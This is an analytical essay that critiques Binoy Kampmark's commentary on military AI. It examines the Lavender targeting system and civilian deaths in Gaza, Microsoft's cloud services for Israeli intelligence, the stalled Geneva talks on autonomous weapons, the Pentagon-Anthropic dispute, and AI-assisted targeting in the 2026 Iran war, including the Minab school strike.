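The timing also supports his view that people were to blame. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* dates the new policy to the hours after the 7 October attack, about two weeks before the army reportedly approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. Airwars, a conflict monitor, also documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, or at least 2,040 in all. It is not known how many of those strikes targeted a person or building that software had recommended.

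In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian, disclosed figures from an Israeli intelligence database. The database lists 47,653 people whom military intelligence considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900. Gaza's Health Ministry put all deaths at about 53,000 at that time. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up 83 percent of the dead.

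That assumption is too strong, because intelligence sources said the database omits fighters whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without formally belonging to either group. The ministry's total is probably also too low, which could raise the civilian share. Israel's outgoing chief of staff claimed in January 2025 that the army had killed 20,000 militants. Even if all of them were among the 53,000, civilians would make up about 62 percent. The IDF did not dispute the findings at first, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect without giving others.

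The database could in principle help test Lavender. Its names reportedly come from documents that the army captured from the two groups, so anyone who had both the database and Lavender's list could count how many of the people Lavender marked are missing from the database. The journalists, however, received only totals, without names.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of AI. The civilian death toll depends on the number of strikes and the average number of civilians each one kills. Suppose software helps an army increase its strikes from 100 to 300, while looser rules raise the average from two civilian deaths per strike to six. Civilian deaths rise from 200 to 1,800, but either change alone would have raised them only to 600. To separate the two effects in Gaza, a researcher would need to know which strikes began with a software recommendation and what rules applied to each strike.

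Later figures suggest that civilians can make up most of the dead even without mass bombing based on Lavender's lists. By April 2024, sources had told +972 Magazine that the army no longer mass-produced junior targets to bomb in their homes. Yet The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025), citing data from the conflict monitor Acled, reports that about 94 percent of those killed in the offensive that began in March 2025 were civilians. The IDF may still have used AI in other ways during those months.

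### Microsoft and the suppliers

Kampmark extended the blame to suppliers in a September 2025 column for Scoop, *Violating The Terms Of Service*. Unit 8200 had reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. He traces the arrangement to a 2021 agreement between Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Yossi Sariel, who wrote *The Human-Machine Team* and commanded the unit at the time. Three sources from the unit had told reporters that Azure helped prepare deadly airstrikes. Kampmark does not say that Lavender ran on Azure.

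Nadella said he had not known what Unit 8200 planned to store. Kampmark calls this "the fool's defence" and suggests that he was lying, since anyone who looked at what the unit does would have known. This is an inference from the unit's reputation, which gave Microsoft good reason to ask questions but does not show what Nadella knew. Even if he was telling the truth, Microsoft could still be at fault. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) notes that the company publicly endorses UN principles under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take more care in conflict zones.

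In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. On 25 September, the company's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that a new review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said that Microsoft had disabled specified services, and that reviewers had examined the company's own business records, not the customer's files. The review could therefore show what the ministry had bought, but not whether a recorded call had led to a strike.

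Kampmark objects that Microsoft treated the matter as a breach of contract, as if Israel had "merely tripped" over the terms of service. He notes that the company kept its other work for Israel and that an Israeli military official said the IDF had lost no operational capability. Unit 8200 had backed up its data before losing access. Cutting off the services may have limited Microsoft's future involvement, but it did not settle who was responsible for the deaths that had already occurred.

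In May 2026 Microsoft announced in *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* that Alon Haimovich, its general manager in Israel, would step down at the end of the month and move to a new career in technology and AI. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his departure to an internal investigation of the subsidiary's work for the defence ministry. Aaj News' *Microsoft Israel head to step down amid military surveillance inquiry* (2026) reports that the investigation looked at whether staff in Israel were open with headquarters, and that several other managers also left. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says the first review had cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least".

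If employees in Israel did mislead headquarters, that would support Nadella's claim of ignorance and shift some of the blame to those employees. On 7 May 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish what it had found. A week later, when Aaj News reported that the inquiry was over, the full findings were still secret.

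## Gaza as a warning about military AI

In his April 2024 column for Scoop, Kampmark argues that Gaza has "put paid to" a "teasing illusion" about military AI in general. The illusion is that well-trained software will make human judgment unnecessary and that it will make war precise. Gaza is a poor test of the first idea because officers still had to approve each bombing, so his argument is mainly about precision.

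Kampmark quotes Brianna Rosen's complaint that AI had lengthened Israel's list of targets and that the army had probably not fully vetted them. These are separate problems, and a longer list can lead to more civilian deaths even when the vetting improves.

### Better software, more deaths

Suppose an army that picks targets by hand attacks 100 a month. One target in five is a mistake, and the average strike kills three civilians. The army then buys software that cuts mistakes to one in ten and helps planners reduce the average to two civilian deaths per strike, but the army now attacks 1,000 targets a month. Wrong targets rise from 20 to 100 a month, and civilian deaths from 300 to 2,000, even though the average strike is more accurate and kills fewer civilians. The software would have reduced civilian deaths only if the army had stayed below 150 strikes a month.

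The example assumes that the extra strikes add to the total violence. If the army would otherwise have shelled the same places with artillery, better targeting could reduce deaths. A faster campaign might also end a war sooner, though in Gaza the pace of the first weeks did not prevent a new offensive in March 2025.

Gaza differs somewhat from the example. Strikes multiplied there while, according to the intelligence officers, checks became shorter and commanders accepted more civilian deaths per strike. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI does not make war precise by itself, but weaker evidence about an army that keeps strict rules and uses the software to check its targets more thoroughly.

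Kampmark generalises from one campaign to military AI without defending the step. Gaza supports him in one respect, because accurate targeting should have been easy there. Sylvia wrote for RUSI that Israel had "as close to perfect intelligence as possible" for a modern battlefield, with decades of archives and almost constant aerial surveillance of militants who had no real air defences. Most armies will know less about their enemies. But Gaza was also unusual in ways that raised the death toll however targets were chosen, since it is crowded and Israel had set out to destroy an entire armed organisation living among civilians.

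### "Misplaced purpose"

In an analysis subtitled "A Case of Misplaced Purpose", Sylvia argues that using AI in targeting is "not inherently inhumane" and that everything depends on how an army trains, tests and employs it. Software could sort surveillance data that would exhaust human analysts and attach a level of certainty to each identification. Unless that level was close to 100 percent, analysts would look for confirmation from phone signals or a human source. Planners could compare the likely civilian deaths from different choices of bomb and location quickly enough to change or cancel a strike. After a strike, analysts would record whom it had killed and use the result to correct the model.

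He found no sign that the IDF was learning from its strikes in this way. Without such corrections, a model repeats its mistakes and may get worse as conditions change. Sylvia concluded that the IDF had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine its choice of targets. He blamed any failures of accuracy "solely on human choices".

He also makes a distinction that Kampmark misses. A precise weapon usually hits what the crew aims at, whereas a discriminate strike hits only the intended target. A guided 900-kilogram bomb can be precise and still kill people hundreds of metres away. Even if the software picked the right man and the bomb hit the right house, his family would still die. This is a stronger argument against the promise of a precise war than a list of the software's errors, because it applies even if the software makes none.

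Kampmark agrees with Sylvia that people are to blame. They draw different lessons, because Sylvia's argument implies that another army could choose differently. To sustain his general warning, Kampmark needs a reason to expect other armies to choose as Israel did. He could argue that armed forces want speed and volume from these tools, but he never sets this reason out fully.

Much evidence supports this warning. Aviv Kochavi praised Israel's target "machine" for its output. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (Rosen, *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, March 2026). US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" (quoted in Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). Laurent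 Gisel, head of the Red Cross unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, complained in Gault's *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (2026) that armies now create targets faster and strike them sooner, which leaves less room for human control.

Speed also has legitimate uses, since an army that finds a missile launcher before it fires may save civilians on its own side. A military can also set a minimum standard of review whatever its software can do, so the pressure towards volume makes another Gaza more likely but not inevitable. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, suggests judging current practice by whether it is "likely to propel us into a more violent future", instead of asking only how to make the weapons comply with the law. This test is close to Kampmark's concern and doesn't require him to show that the software itself causes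 harm.

### The September 2026 column and the Geneva talks

Kampmark begins his September 2026 column with a joint appeal by António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously. They wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people. (Kampmark dates the appeal to "this month", but Common Dreams' *'Risks Have Intensified'* (2026) covered it on 26 August.) He also quotes Gisel, who explains that unpredictability matters because, after launch, a soldier may surrender or be wounded, or civilians may walk into the area.

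Kampmark doubts that any of this will help. "These are not remarkable warnings," he writes. The UN and the Red Cross had issued a similar appeal in 2023, asking states to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition had been campaigning since 2013. He calls some of the coalition's language "fairly airy stuff" and says the group has made little meaningful progress recently. He sees the military establishment's "unshakeable" faith in its machines as the obstacle.

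Gaza is his first example of that faith. He describes Lavender, this time correctly, as a decision-support system, and repeats the figure of 37,000 targets. He covers the Gospel and Where's Daddy? in a single sentence, and offers no new evidence about any of the three systems. His second example is the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on autonomous systems.

The outcome of a meeting in Geneva ten weeks later supported his pessimism. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, but could not agree on a mandate for a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The meeting ended on the morning of 21 November. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal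 rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), so the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Drafting will continue until 2028, and a group of experts will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The 2026 deadline has therefore passed without a treaty, as Kampmark expected, but his explanation for the failure is only partly right. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed a binding instrument, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted negotiators to finish one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the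 Guardian's reporting. Most governments present did not share the faith Kampmark describes, or at least were ready to limit it. But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments could block a treaty.

### Would a ban have covered Lavender?

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably not have prevented the bombing of the people Lavender had marked, because officers authorised the bombing.

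The talks concerned a real problem, since autonomous weapons have already killed people, but Lavender raises a different one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone flew with no link to them, failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering nearby. The operators, he writes, "selected a target category, not a victim". According to the Lavender investigation, that software supplied the name of a particular man, and an officer then approved his killing.

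Broader wording might cover such a case. Mélanie Régimbal, the UN's disarmament chief in Geneva, whom Kampmark also quotes, wants to prohibit systems that kill without "control and judgment". If a treaty required genuine judgment, a state could hardly comply by having an officer listen for a man's voice. The drafters would have to specify what a reviewer must see and how free he is to say no, and outsiders would struggle to verify either. Gisel told Gault that AI support systems that exclude people from the decision need their own limits.

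Kampmark moves between the two kinds of technology without discussing this gap. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, thinks much of the danger lies there. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the interviewer sums up his view as "less about killer drones and more about generals over-trusting their dashboards".

The Anthropic dispute has the same gap. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a $200 million contract and accepted its restrictions on use. The January 2026 strategy then required contracts to allow "any lawful use". Rosen recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on keeping the bans on mass surveillance within the United States and on fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a "supply chain risk", a label the government had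 previously used against vendors linked to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. The Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI, which accepted the clause on lawful use but reportedly negotiated its own ban on directing fully autonomous weapons.

Kampmark treats the quarrel as further proof that armed forces want no limits, and it does show the Pentagon resisting one. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) adds that the January memo apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". But Anthropic's prohibition applied only to weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its model, Claude, was already part of the Pentagon's main targeting software, and the company had not objected to decision support as such. The two sides were therefore not fighting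 over the kind of system that Kampmark condemned in Gaza. Rosen makes a similar point when she writes that target generation falls "below the threshold of lethal autonomy" and that neither law nor policy has dealt properly with the harm it does to civilians.

In October, Kampmark (2026) widened the charge again in *Perilous Surrender*. He called the Anthropic affair a "hiccup" and reported "mixed results" from the company's attempts to overturn the ban. He was more troubled by GenAI.mil, which offers chatbots to more than three million Pentagon staff and contractors. He saw it as the beginning of "cognitive surrender". Much of what he describes there is office work, such as organising files and finding citations. Staff may well come to rely on the chatbots too much, but we can infer little from such work about how carefully officers approve air strikes.

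### Iran and the Minab school

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a closer comparison. American forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture. Commanders can use the system to rank targets by importance and match each to a nearby unit and a weapon. After a strike, it can read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

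By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The IDF reported a somewhat higher rate, about 430 a day, for the first weeks in Gaza. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, praised the software for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The strike figures fit Kampmark's warning about volume. But the targets Klare lists are command posts, air defences and industrial sites, so the campaign looks more like the reported use of the Gospel than Lavender's lists of men to bomb at home.

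Iran may confirm a point Kampmark made in his September 2025 column on Microsoft, also for Scoop. Citing the journalist Antony Loewenstein, he wrote that Palestinians "remain test subjects" for new weapons, targeting methods and surveillance, and that this testing had created a worldwide industry. In *AI*, a study of the autonomous weapons business, Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) likewise call Gaza a testing ground, along with Ukraine, Iran and Lebanon.

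But Maven did not come from Gaza; the Pentagon started it in 2017 to search drone footage for militant hideouts. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, which Sylvia wrote with two colleagues, points out that the principles behind such tools were already familiar to both militaries. Israeli methods may have influenced American ones, since the two countries fought Iran together. However, Kampmark does not trace a product, contract or procedure from one military to the other, which would be needed to show that influence.

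On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The site had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Citing a preliminary military assessment, Klare reports that the site had been included in an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He cites officials who told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Sylvia and his colleagues blame the error on old data and human carelessness, though they think AI tools were "almost certainly involved" in preparing the strike. The investigation was still under way when Klare wrote in May 2026, though US officials had told The New York Times that it had found the United States responsible.

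These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to update the map, and software that draws on an outdated map can put a school on a target list as quickly as a barracks. For Kampmark's argument, the important question is whether the pace of the first day, when US forces reportedly hit over 1,000 targets, left anyone time to compare the map with a recent photograph. If it did not, Minab supports his warning about haste, even if the original mistake was human. A recent photograph might have saved the children in Minab. The bombings of family homes in Gaza that he wrote about in 2024 were a different failure, because the officers responsible already expected families to be inside.
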